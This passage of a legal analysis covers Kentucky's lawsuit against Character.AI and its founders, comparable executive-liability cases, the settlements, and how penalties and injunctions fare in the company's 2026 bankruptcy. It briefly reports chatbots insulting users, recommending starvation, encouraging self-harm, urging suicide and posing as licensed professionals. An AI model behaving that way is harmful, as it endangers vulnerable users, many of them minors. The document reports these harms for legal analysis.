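New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta and Zuckerberg in December 2023 after an undercover investigation into the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms. The case is a closer comparison for Kentucky because the plaintiff was a state suing in its own court.

On 30 May 2024 Judge Bryan Biedscheid dismissed Zuckerberg from the case but kept Meta in it. Bryan (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s request to be dropped from a lawsuit*, reports only that the state's arguments for keeping Zuckerberg hadn't persuaded the judge, who said this could change with the evidence. It is therefore unclear whether the problem was jurisdiction, the lack of specific acts or something else. Torrez's office said it would keep considering whether to name him.

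Meta also argued that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over it because its platforms are available worldwide and it hadn't aimed them at New Mexicans, but the company remained in the case. Shazeer and De Freitas can make this argument more strongly because they personally had no accounts with anyone in Kentucky.

Losing Zuckerberg as a defendant did little harm to New Mexico's case, since the state went on to win a $375 million penalty verdict against Meta, which could pay it. Kentucky's corporate defendant is bankrupt, so the individual defendants matter much more to Kentucky than Zuckerberg did to New Mexico.

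### The ruling on Shazeer and De Freitas in Florida

Megan Garcia sued Shazeer and De Freitas along with Character Technologies and Google, and both founders asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the claims against them. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, De Freitas suggested that Garcia had sued him in a "misguided 'kitchen sink' effort" or to pressure the other defendants. Shazeer argued that he couldn't be liable personally or as a corporate officer.

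The founders also objected that Garcia had grouped the defendants together without explaining who had done what. Judge Anne Conway found her complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough, because a plaintiff may group defendants if she alleges that all of them were responsible for the same conduct. Coleman brings all five of his counts against "Defendants", so he will want a Kentucky judge to allow such grouping too.

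The bigger dispute was over whether a Florida court had power over two Californians. Garcia's lawyers conceded that neither Florida's long-arm statute nor the Due Process Clause gave it that power directly. They relied entirely on the alter ego theory to extend the court's power over the company to the founders. In Florida this requires three things:

- The shareholders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence.
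- They used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose.
- That misuse injured the plaintiff.

Conway didn't decide whether Garcia could prove any of these allegations. The founders' sworn statements about jurisdiction didn't address the alter ego argument, and the founders said they hadn't realized Garcia was making it. That was understandable, because her complaint never uses the phrase "alter ego". In the *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Conway wrote that some of Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" the theory. She denied the founders' motion without prejudice so that Garcia could gather evidence about jurisdiction, and allowed the founders to refile it in 90 days.

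Conway postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent Garcia, overstated the win by reporting that the court had jurisdiction because of the founders' personal involvement in the product.

Coleman can still cite the ruling. He makes, in almost the same words, two of the allegations that Conway thought might support the theory: that the founders directed, controlled or participated in the company's practices, and that they personally coded and designed a substantial portion of the model. But Conway found only that the allegations could "conceivably" support it, which is a low bar, and Garcia had also alleged an improper purpose. She claimed that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". Coleman would need to develop something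 similar to benefit from the order in the same way.

The concession by Garcia's lawyers should worry Coleman more. Parents suing in Texas took a similar position in April 2025, arguing that the founders were the company's alter egos despite having no personal connections to Texas (MLex, *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue*, 2025). So lawyers in two states didn't rely on a direct connection between the founders and the state, though they had every reason to find one. Coleman pleads both direct contacts and alter ego. Other plaintiffs' concessions don't bind him, but he will have to find contacts with Kentucky that are stronger than the founders' contacts with Florida or Texas.

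Shazeer filed his motion again. In her Senate testimony, Garcia cites her lawyers' opposition to it, dated 8 September 2025, and an attached exhibit, so her lawyers had probably collected at least some evidence by then. She also told the senators that Shazeer had "bragged on podcasts" that the product was designed to "replace your mom". Nobody has quoted a personal statement of that kind from De Freitas. The court does not seem to have ruled on the renewed motion before the parties settled.

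### The founders settle

On 7 January 2026 the parties, including the founders, told the court that they had agreed to a settlement in principle after mediation. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the court filing lists Shazeer and De Freitas alongside Character.AI and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

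Conway dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Finalizing it took about nine months. In a filing Moen found, the New York plaintiff describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants". A California probate court approved that settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Garcia dismissed her case for good on 15 October, and the Texas case ended the same way on 21 October.

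No admission by either founder is public. The terms are confidential, and the court did not decide whether Shazeer or De Freitas had done anything wrong. Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, issued a joint statement in January. In the passages Duffy quotes, they praise the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and do not mention fault.

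It is also unknown whether the founders contributed their own money or whether the company, its insurers or Google paid everything. If others paid, the settlement cost the founders very little. Coleman therefore can't use it as evidence that Shazeer and De Freitas were liable. Courts also generally don't let a plaintiff use a defendant's settlement to prove liability for the same claim.

The settlement also kept a jury from hearing the evidence about the founders, and it ended the Florida and Texas disputes over jurisdiction without a decision. A ruling in either state might have shown whether Coleman's alter ego theory had any chance.

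### Two Amazon executives

*FTC v. Amazon* shows that technology executives can lose in court. The FTC accused Amazon of tricking people into joining its Prime membership program and making it hard to cancel. The agency also personally sued several executives who had worked on Prime, but not the company's founder, Jeff Bezos.

In September 2025 Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them the terms. He also held that two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the agency proved at trial. The case settled for $2.5 billion days later, after the trial had started.

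ZwillGen's lawyers had predicted that the Zuckerberg decision would make it harder for the FTC to hold executives liable. That evidently didn't happen in the Amazon case. The FTC had a federal consumer protection statute, a federal test that is easier to meet, and years of emails and meetings connecting the two men to specific decisions about Prime. Kentucky has a comparable statute, but it is unclear whether the court will apply the federal test, and the state has so far published no such internal evidence about either Character.AI founder.

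### The suits against Sam Altman

The best-known private case against Altman is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They claim Altman brought forward the May 2024 launch of the GPT-4o model to get ahead of Google, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Altman in California, with similar claims about a rushed launch.

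These allegations are more specific than those against Zuckerberg. The Raines identify one decision, roughly when Altman made it, and whom he allegedly overruled. If they can prove it, Altman took part in releasing a product he had been told wasn't ready, and the parties won't need to argue about whether running OpenAI is enough to make him liable. The Raines also avoid a dispute over jurisdiction by suing in California, where Altman lives. Coleman cites a remark by Shazeer about launching as fast as possible, but he doesn't allege that anybody at Character.AI asked for a delay.

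Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes a ten-count consumer protection suit that seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harms caused by ChatGPT. Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that Uthmeier had already opened an investigation of the company and widened it to include possible criminal charges.

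Uthmeier has an advantage over Coleman because he can cite a Florida decision on suing individuals under the state's consumer law, and Coleman has no Kentucky equivalent. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court held that a plaintiff can sue an individual under that law if he directly took part in the deception, without having to pierce the corporate veil.

In September 2026 Uthmeier also asked for a temporary injunction, which Coleman did not request in his complaint. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new AI models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Altman could carry out such an order because he runs OpenAI, while Shazeer and De Freitas can't do so at Character.AI. But an injunction against a company normally binds officers who know about it, even if they aren't defendants. Suing Altman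 by name therefore matters mostly for any money he might have to pay, and for what would happen if he left OpenAI.

More states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Moen counted at least six, while *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reported eight. Their attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

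It is unclear whether any of the eight also sued Altman. Both sources describe these as suits against OpenAI, but Moen's summary describes Florida's suit the same way, even though Florida named him. If none of the eight sued him, Florida's and Kentucky's choice of defendants would be an exception among states. In a May article for Bloomberg Government, O'Melveny lawyers called Kentucky's complaint a template that other states could adapt. They were referring to its theories about chatbots and children, and their advice to companies covers age checks, design and testing but not lawsuits against executives.

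No judge had ruled on any of the state suits against OpenAI by 25 October, according to Moen. He also found no decision holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. His survey covers federal dockets and attorneys general's websites, so it could miss a ruling in a state court, where the Raines sued.

| Case | Leaders sued | Plaintiff | Personal involvement alleged | Outcome for the leaders |
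|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal social media cases | Zuckerberg | Private plaintiffs in 25 cases | Controlled design, reassured the public, rejected safety proposals | Dismissed in April and November 2024 |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Zuckerberg | State | Led a company that put profit ahead of children's safety | Dismissed in May 2024 |
| Garcia | Shazeer, De Freitas | Parent | Coded the model, directed staff, left Google to avoid its safety rules | Jurisdiction left open in May 2025, then settled |
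| Texas family case | Shazeer, De Freitas | Parents | Financed, designed and coded the app | Settled without a ruling on the merits |
| FTC v. Amazon | Executives who worked on Prime | Federal agency | Made decisions about how people joined and canceled | Two held liable for whatever the agency proved, then settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Altman | Parents | Brought a launch forward and overruled safety staff | No liability finding reported by late October 2026 |
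| Florida v. OpenAI | Altman | State | Personal responsibility for harms from ChatGPT | No ruling by late October 2026 |

The acts alleged explain these results better than the type of plaintiff does, since a state lost its claim against Zuckerberg just as private plaintiffs did. Zuckerberg got out of the federal cases because the plaintiffs could not point to a time when he ordered the concealment. The Amazon executives lost after the FTC had gathered evidence of their work on the practice itself. Timing also matters, because the plaintiffs suing Zuckerberg lost before they could gather such evidence.

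The head of an AI company now faces a realistic risk of being sued personally after a child's death, but the risk of being found liable is still remote unless the plaintiff obtains records showing what the executive knew and decided.

### The argument over suing leaders personally

Supporters of personal liability point out that a company can pay only what it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that someone who can't pay for all the harm he might cause has too little reason to be careful. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay for the harm their company does, because shareholders of a dangerous business keep its profits but can lose no more than they invested.

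Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from Character.AI's deal with Google in August 2024, and the company he left was bankrupt 26 months later. The threat of a penalty against the company would do little to deter a founder who expected to leave before it was imposed. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, welcomed Conway's ruling as a chance to hold technology companies "and their developers" accountable.

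But investors also left with $88 a share, and nobody has sued them. Hansmann and Kraakman's reasoning would apply to them as well as to the founders. The deterrence argument is also much stronger for disgorgement than for the penalties Coleman emphasizes. The maximum penalty of $6,000 for the public safety statements from Shazeer's time at the company wouldn't deter anyone in his position.

The most common objection is that lawsuits like these blame the wrong person. ZwillGen's lawyers write that regulators used to reserve personal claims for businesses that were hard to distinguish from their owners, such as sole proprietorships, but now pursue leaders of companies with many layers of decision-making. The firm is arguing against the FTC's policy, so it has an interest in making the practice look new. Still, the chief executive of a large company often knows little about a particular design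 decision and is the easiest person to quote. Goldman's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability for Social Media “Addiction”* accuses the plaintiffs in the federal cases of "cherrypicking random public statements" and trying to present them as a sinister plot.

Kentucky's choice of defendants is open to the criticism that it rests on a founder's fame or wealth rather than on evidence of what he did. Coleman sued De Freitas but not Karandeep Anand, who made half of the safety statements on Coleman's list.

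Hindsight is another difficulty, because jurors who know that Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta died will struggle to judge the September 2022 launch as it looked at the time, more than two months before ChatGPT came out. This objection is much weaker if somebody warned the founders beforehand, so Google's alleged refusal to release Meena and LaMDA is very important to Coleman's case.

Personal liability could also make leaders too cautious. An executive may hold back a useful product if he could lose his own fortune when it hurts someone but gets only a small part of the benefit when it helps people. Goldman goes much further in his post on the Garcia ruling, suggesting that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That looks exaggerated, because the industry has kept growing through two years of these lawsuits.

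A more realistic danger is that executives will avoid learning about risks. According to ZwillGen, Rogers worried that under the plaintiffs' theory Zuckerberg could be liable for failing to disclose any negative report he received. An executive who took that seriously would ask for fewer reports. Companies may also publish less safety research if it makes their researchers easier to sue. Coleman, for example, uses the founders' own LaMDA paper as evidence of what they knew. Courts could reduce this problem by requiring proof that the leader made or approved a harmful decision, rather than only knew about a risk.

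Regulators can also hold founders accountable without making them pay money. In January 2023 the FTC finalized a settlement with the alcohol delivery app Drizly and its co-founder and chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over a data breach. Rellas agreed to set up a security program at any future company he runs that collects data from more than a set number of people. An order like that applies at the founder's next company, where he can do something about safety. Coleman didn't ask for one, although Shazeer has gone on to another chatbot company.

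## From filing to the unredacted complaint, January to October 2026

Coleman filed the suit just after noon on 8 January, and it went to Judge Phillip Shepherd of Franklin Circuit Court. The public knows very little about what happened in court over the next nine months. The next reported step came on 7 October, when Coleman filed an unredacted complaint, five days before Character Technologies went into bankruptcy.

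### Nine months with no reported ruling

The clerk issued seven summonses, three for the company and two for each founder. Each summons gave the recipient 20 days from delivery to respond in writing or risk a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when nobody contests the case. In the copies that the Kentucky Attorney General posted online, the spaces for recording delivery are blank, as they would be on the day of filing, so it is unclear when the 20 days began for any defendant.

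Nobody seems to have reported an answer from a defendant, a motion to dismiss, an attempt to move the case to federal court, or a ruling by Shepherd. This is weak evidence that none exists, because state trial court filings often go unnoticed unless one side publicizes them. The O'Melveny lawyers who analyzed the suit for Bloomberg Government in May also mentioned no ruling. A default judgment is unlikely, since Coleman would surely have announced it. Presumably the defendants responded or the state gave them more time.

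Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok suggests how Character.AI might respond. Coleman sued TikTok in October 2024, and three months later the company moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the court lacked personal jurisdiction, that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claims, and that the complaint didn't state a valid claim. The state took another two months to reply. On a similar schedule, a motion from Character.AI could have been pending for much of 2026.

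The gap in the public record matters most for the founders. Under Kentucky's civil rules, a defendant who doesn't object to personal jurisdiction in his first response loses the right to do so. The objection is one of the best defenses Shazeer and De Freitas have, so their lawyers probably raised it in time, but only the court file would confirm that.

The defendants would have had trouble moving the case to federal court. Coleman pleaded only state-law claims, and a federal defense such as Section 230 doesn't give a federal court jurisdiction. Federal courts also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state doesn't count as a citizen for this purpose. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a state suing alone under its consumer laws had not brought a "mass action" that belonged in federal court, even though it sought restitution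 for its residents.

### Why Kentucky blacked out parts of the complaint

Coleman put a redacted complaint on the public docket and asked Shepherd to seal the full version "conditionally". KRS 367.250 forbids his office to publish information it obtains through its consumer protection powers, except as far as law enforcement in the public interest requires. His office had also signed an agreement with Character Technologies that let the company mark documents as confidential and required the state to black out material from them in court filings. The complaint quotes several of the confidential documents and reproduces screenshots.

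The agreement was with the company alone. Coleman writes in his motion that "Defendants" produced the documents, but he doesn't mention any from Shazeer or De Freitas personally.

Kentucky courts presume that the public may read court records. A judge can seal a document if the reasons for secrecy outweigh that presumption, which is stronger for material that matters to the judge's decisions. Coleman argued that without a seal, witnesses and targets in future investigations might be reluctant to hand over documents.

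But he took no position on whether the passages should stay secret. He reserved the right to challenge the redactions and said he would ask the defendants to accept a less redacted version. The order he drafted for Shepherd would seal the material and let the court decide later whether the company had been entitled to mark it confidential. The posted draft is unsigned and has the wrong year, and it isn't publicly known whether Shepherd signed a corrected one.

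### How the text came out

Coleman's office shared the unredacted complaint with Reuters, and Horwitz published the main allegations on 8 October, the day after the filing. Horwitz doesn't explain what allowed Coleman to file the complaint unredacted. The company may have consented or withdrawn its confidentiality claims, or Shepherd may have ordered the release. Coleman could also have relied on the law enforcement exception in KRS 367.250, but that seems less likely because the exception wouldn't have freed him from his contract with the company.

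The release probably didn't cause the bankruptcy, because companies usually spend weeks preparing a Chapter 11 filing. But it helped other states. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general cited figures from Kentucky's complaint in a notice they filed in the bankruptcy court.

Character Technologies handed over documents under a confidentiality agreement, and the public later read what was in them. If the company consented to the release or a judge weighed both sides' arguments, companies that Coleman investigates in future would have little to complain about. If neither happened, they will have good reason to hold documents back, which is the problem Coleman described to Shepherd in January.

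### What the released passages add

Kentucky's complaint cites company records showing that by 13 March 2025 people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts on Character.AI, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The 40 attorneys general repeated these figures in their notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The figures also fit a gap in the complaint's January version, where a paragraph in the section on age checks begins "As of March 2025" and the rest is blacked out.

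The company was counting all accounts ever created, not current users. The attorneys general argue that because the company didn't check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025, it probably classified many minors' data as adult data.

Other passages contain chats from 2025. In one, a user was unhappy with their appearance, and a chatbot insulted them and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. Coleman alleges that at least some of the users were children, but he doesn't give everyone's age.

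Horwitz reports that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. Coleman told Shepherd that the January version disclosed everything that was already public, so the chats redacted in it probably came from the company's files, or from something else his office obtained in its investigation, rather than from news reports. If they came from the company's files, the company had the chats but may not have read them until the state demanded them.

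One sentence in the January version appears to give the number of chat threads of a particular kind, but both the number and the kind are blacked out. The number would be much better evidence of how common the problem was than a few shocking examples. Neither Horwitz nor Oberoi, who also covered the release, reports it.

The public can now also read part of the complaint that a user sent to the help center in March 2025. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness, and urged suicide. The user wrote five months after the company's first big round of safety measures and three months after it restricted which characters minors could use. Horwitz doesn't report what the minor who complained in June 2025 wrote.

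### What the company knew and what the founders knew

Kentucky can show that a violation was willful by proving inexcusable carelessness, and the released records help it prove this against the company. The account figures make it hard for Character Technologies to claim that it had no idea how many minors used the app. The figures don't prove wrongdoing by themselves, because the company openly allowed teenagers to use the app, and any responsible company would count them. They also don't prove that the company knew its chatbots were harming anyone.

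The figures could matter more for users under 13. In a paragraph that was never redacted, Coleman alleges that the defendants tracked these children's usage. The state's data protection act requires a parent's consent to process the data of a "known" child. If the records include accounts with a declared age under 13, the company can't easily deny that those users were "known" children.

The complaints from users are better evidence that the company knew about harm. The automated reply to the March email suggests that nobody read the message promptly. That would be a decent defense if Kentucky had to prove an intent to deceive, but it could help the state when carelessness is enough.

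The complaints came in March and June 2025, so Coleman can use them to help show that the safety promises Anand made from July onward were willfully false, but not that the company's promises from early 2024 were.

Character Technologies could answer that two complaints are very few for an app with 20 million monthly users. To rebut this, Kentucky would need to show how many similar complaints came in, who read them, and what employees proposed to do about them. The press reports of the unredacted complaint don't mention such evidence.

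The chats, the complaints and the account total all date from after Shazeer and De Freitas left the company, so they don't show what the two founders knew while they ran it. Coleman writes that "Defendants" track usage, as if the founders were still doing so.

The account records could still lead to evidence against the founders. They ran the company for about 22 of the 30 months between the website's launch and the March 2025 count, so a large share of those 2.1 million accounts probably existed when they left. The company can presumably sort accounts by creation date, and it may have kept the usage reports its executives received. A report to Shazeer in early 2024 showing hundreds of thousands of declared minors would be more useful to Kentucky than the 2025 total.

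Even that report would show only that he knew who was using the app. To prove he knew it was hurting them, Coleman would need complaints or staff warnings that reached him while he was in charge.

### Replies from Character.AI and Google

When Coleman sued, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the allegations and called user safety its highest priority. The company was "disappointed" that he had sued instead of "continuing our collaborative dialogue", and it would keep defending its technology, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The confidentiality agreement supports the company's claim that it had been in contact with Coleman's office for months. It is harder to judge how collaborative that contact was, since an attorney general investigating a consumer law violation can demand documents.

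The company did not immediately respond when Horwitz asked for comment in October. Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products, but its denial doesn't cover the technology license or the rehiring of the founders. Neither WKMS nor Horwitz quotes Shazeer, De Freitas or a lawyer for them.

### The states that negotiated

The Connecticut Attorney General lists Kentucky among the signers of the December 2025 letter to Character Technologies and other AI companies. The signers demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned that the companies could face civil and criminal liability.

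Several states had been investigating Character.AI since the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death in 2024. The Illinois Attorney General, who took part, announced that the states had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Bot Mutiny lists some of the concerns, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals, minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, weak age checks and misleading claims about safety.

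These states tried to agree on terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy, according to the attorneys general's October notice. Kentucky's was still the only attorney general to have sued the company at that point. Pennsylvania's medical board, rather than its attorney general, had brought that state's action in May over a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor.

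Neither side has explained why the talks failed, and it isn't clear whether Kentucky took part in them before it sued. The states may have wanted money that the company didn't have, or restrictions that it thought would drive users away. Their October notice gives some idea of the terms they had in mind. They wanted any buyer of the business to check ages with something better than a typed birthdate and to remove characters that posed as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

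By mid-October neither suing nor negotiating had produced a publicly reported court order or binding agreement, though Kentucky's lawsuit had put the company's own account figures on the public record. The states that negotiated had taken a reasonable risk, because a settlement can protect children years before a contested case reaches judgment. If they had settled by the summer of 2026, the limits on minors' chats could have been legally binding before the company went up for sale.

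## Bankruptcy, October to December 2026: what happens to the penalties and the injunction

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case 26-11603). Kentucky can keep suing the company but probably won't collect a penalty from it. The app is likely to have a new owner before any Kentucky judge rules on an injunction.

### Why the company filed and what it owed

The company filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating under a court's supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blames its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. According to Koebler, the bankruptcy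 documents show that the company was still losing a lot of cash after making its product worse for users.

Costs were probably a bigger problem for the company than its legal troubles, although CBS News put legal troubles ahead of operational ones in its headline. The company listed costs first, and it had already settled the family cases. It had also signed a services agreement with Disney on 18 September, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice reproduced on the company's blog. Coleman filed the unredacted complaint almost three weeks later. But his lawsuit had been pending since January, so it may well be part of what the company meant by "regulatory engagement".

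The company's assets for sale were the app and website, the Character.AI brand, its AI models and other intellectual property, and its users' accounts. Its audience had apparently shrunk. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office counted 12 million monthly users worldwide. The figure in Coleman's complaint was 20 million.

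### The lawsuit can continue, up to a point

A bankruptcy filing triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits and debt collection against the company. Under the police power exception, 11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4), a government can continue a case that enforces its police or regulatory power. It can also enforce any judgment it wins except a money judgment.

Kentucky Attorney General Coleman's suit should qualify as a use of the police power, which ordinarily includes stopping a company from misleading parents about a product for children. Courts look at whether a government is mainly protecting the public or mainly pursuing money for itself or for particular people, so it isn't decisive that the first paragraph of the complaint calls the suit a "civil enforcement action."

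Two decisions by the federal appeals court that covers Delaware show what Kentucky can do during the bankruptcy. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), Pennsylvania wanted a bankrupt coal company to repair land it had mined. The court let the state enforce its order, even though the repairs would cost money, because the state wasn't collecting a debt. In *United States v. Nicolet* (1988), the federal government sued a bankrupt manufacturer for the cost of cleaning up asbestos waste. The court let the government pursue a judgment for a definite sum, but not collect the money.

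Kentucky could therefore take the company to trial, prove willful violations and get a judgment for, say, $54.6 million, but it couldn't collect the money outside the bankruptcy. It could enforce an injunction immediately. If the company violated the injunction, however, any resulting $25,000 penalty would be another money judgment, which Kentucky also couldn't collect outside the bankruptcy.

Restitution is the request the stay is most likely to block, because it would benefit individual subscribers. In *Chao v. Hospital Staffing Services* (2001), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky refused to apply the exception to a Labor Department suit that would mostly have helped a bankrupt company's unpaid workers. Coleman's restitution request is a small part of a case about protecting the public, so it probably wouldn't cause the whole suit to be stayed.

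Bankruptcy doesn't give the company a new way to move the case to federal court either. The statute that lets parties move bankruptcy-related cases there, 28 U.S.C. 1452, excludes suits in which a government enforces its police or regulatory power. The company could ask the Delaware bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, for a separate order halting the Kentucky case, arguing that defending it uses up creditors' money. Judges are reluctant to issue such orders against governments.

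A more likely problem for Kentucky is that nobody will contest the case. A company that is about to sell everything has little reason to pay lawyers to argue about how Kentucky counts violations. Coleman might get a default judgment or a settlement for a large sum, but other companies would learn little from either about whether his legal theories are right.

### Where a penalty ranks among the debts

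Kentucky has to file a claim in the bankruptcy to get a share of the company's money. Federal law gives governments at least 180 days from the start of a case, so Coleman has until about 10 April 2027. He doesn't need a judgment first. Judge Shannon can estimate the claim's value if waiting for a trial in Franklin County would delay payments to other creditors.

In a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the kind in which a trustee liquidates a company, the money goes out in roughly this order:

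1. Lenders with collateral, from the value of that collateral
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers and bankers
3. Priority debts, such as recent wages and taxes
4. Ordinary unsecured debts, such as suppliers' bills and refunds to customers
5. Penalties that don't compensate anyone for a financial loss
6. Shareholders

Coleman can win the penalties without proving that anybody lost money. That makes them easier to win in court, but it also means they should rank near the bottom of the debts to be paid if the company goes bankrupt, so Kentucky would find them harder to collect.

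Chapter 11 has no equivalent rule on penalties, so Coleman could argue that Kentucky's penalties should rank equally with suppliers' claims. He could cite *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators of Utah* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy court couldn't rank a tax penalty below other unsecured debts in a Chapter 11 case simply because it was a penalty.

But a creditor that rejects a Chapter 11 plan must get at least as much as it would have in Chapter 7, where suppliers are paid before Kentucky. So unless there was enough money to pay ordinary debts in full, a single supplier that rejected the plan could block it if it gave the penalties an equal share. The company could also convert its case to Chapter 7 after the sale, and that order of payment would then apply directly.

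Restitution would rank with ordinary debts because it repays a loss. Disgorgement could be treated as compensation if the money goes to subscribers, or as a penalty if the state keeps it. In bankruptcy, the small refunds might be the only money from the company that reaches Kentuckians.

Penalties for anything the company did after 12 October might rank higher, as a cost of running the business during the bankruptcy. The generous counting rules of April 2026 would cover that period too, but Coleman would need evidence of new violations. The appeals court for Delaware also refused this higher rank to a criminal fine in *Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Resources v. Tri-State Clinical Laboratories* (1999), and the same reasoning might apply to a civil penalty.

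### The auction money beside the penalty estimate

The company sold itself in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of its technology, along with certain legal claims the company owned. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million for the app and the rest of the business. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Smirks and Pangs was formed in Delaware on 13 November, a day before the company chose it as the opening bidder.

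At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won with a much better offer. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash portion in its headline. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company values the whole bid at over $32 million, including "other valuable consideration". Most of the difference is presumably debt that the buyer will take over, since its opening bid included assumed debt. That would help the creditors who are owed that debt, but it wouldn't add cash for the others.

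The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before legal and banking fees. So if penalties rank behind ordinary debts and the company has no other large source of money, Kentucky gets nothing, whether the court finds six violations or 280,800.

The table shows the result if Kentucky instead won an equal rank. It uses the earlier penalty estimates, at $2,000 per violation, and assumes, for simplicity, that $4.7 million goes to bankruptcy costs and higher-ranking debts, $40 million is left, and other unsecured creditors have claims of exactly $50 million.

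| One violation per | Penalty | Kentucky's share at equal rank | What other creditors recover | Kentucky's share if penalties rank last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety statement | $12,000 | $9,600 | 80% | $0 |
| Day before the lawsuit | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | 76% | $0 |
| Declared minor's account in Kentucky | $54.6 million | $20.9 million | 38% | $0 |
| Any Kentucky account | $561.6 million | $36.7 million | 7% | $0 |

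With the largest penalty, Kentucky would take about 92% of the money, and suppliers and other creditors would get 7 cents for each dollar they are owed. The best argument for ranking penalties last is that those creditors didn't mislead parents. Other states could file penalty claims too, and each one would reduce Kentucky's share.

Kentucky would still hold its judgment for the penalty after the payout, because a corporation that sells everything and closes doesn't get a discharge, the court order that cancels a debtor's remaining debts. But the company would have no app, staff or money.

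Some of the business's value may never reach the creditors. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) links to an October article on Rijo's site, PPC Land. According to that article's headline, Disney had budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff. If that figure is right, Disney set aside nine times as much for the staff as for the bankrupt company's technology. The 2024 Google deal followed the same pattern. Paying employees for future work is legal, and employees are not assets that can be auctioned for creditors. Still, $180 million is more than three times the company's known debts.

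### Whether an injunction could follow the app to its buyer

The court notice describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". This means the buyer takes the assets without the seller's old debts and the claims against it, which attach to the sale money instead. Buyers pay more for a business when they know what they are getting, so such a sale can help creditors as a group even though they can no longer pursue the business.

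Delaware is a good place for a buyer to seek this protection. The appeals court that covers Delaware held in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003) that American Airlines bought the bankrupt airline TWA's assets free of employment discrimination claims, including some brought by a federal agency. So a sale can also cut off a government's claim for money over the seller's past conduct.

Smirks and Pangs, the buyer, signed a contract on 16 November that requires a court order finding it not liable for "any user interactions" from before the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The order also mustn't impose obligations the buyer hasn't agreed to. The first condition threatens Kentucky's penalties. The second is a bigger threat to an injunction, because any useful safety term would impose an obligation on the buyer.

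In theory, an injunction is more likely than a penalty to survive bankruptcy. A debt is an obligation to pay money, and an order to stop a continuing harm usually isn't one. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware drew this distinction in *In re Torwico Electronics* (1993), holding that a bankrupt manufacturer couldn't treat New Jersey's demand to clean up leaking waste as a creditor's claim.

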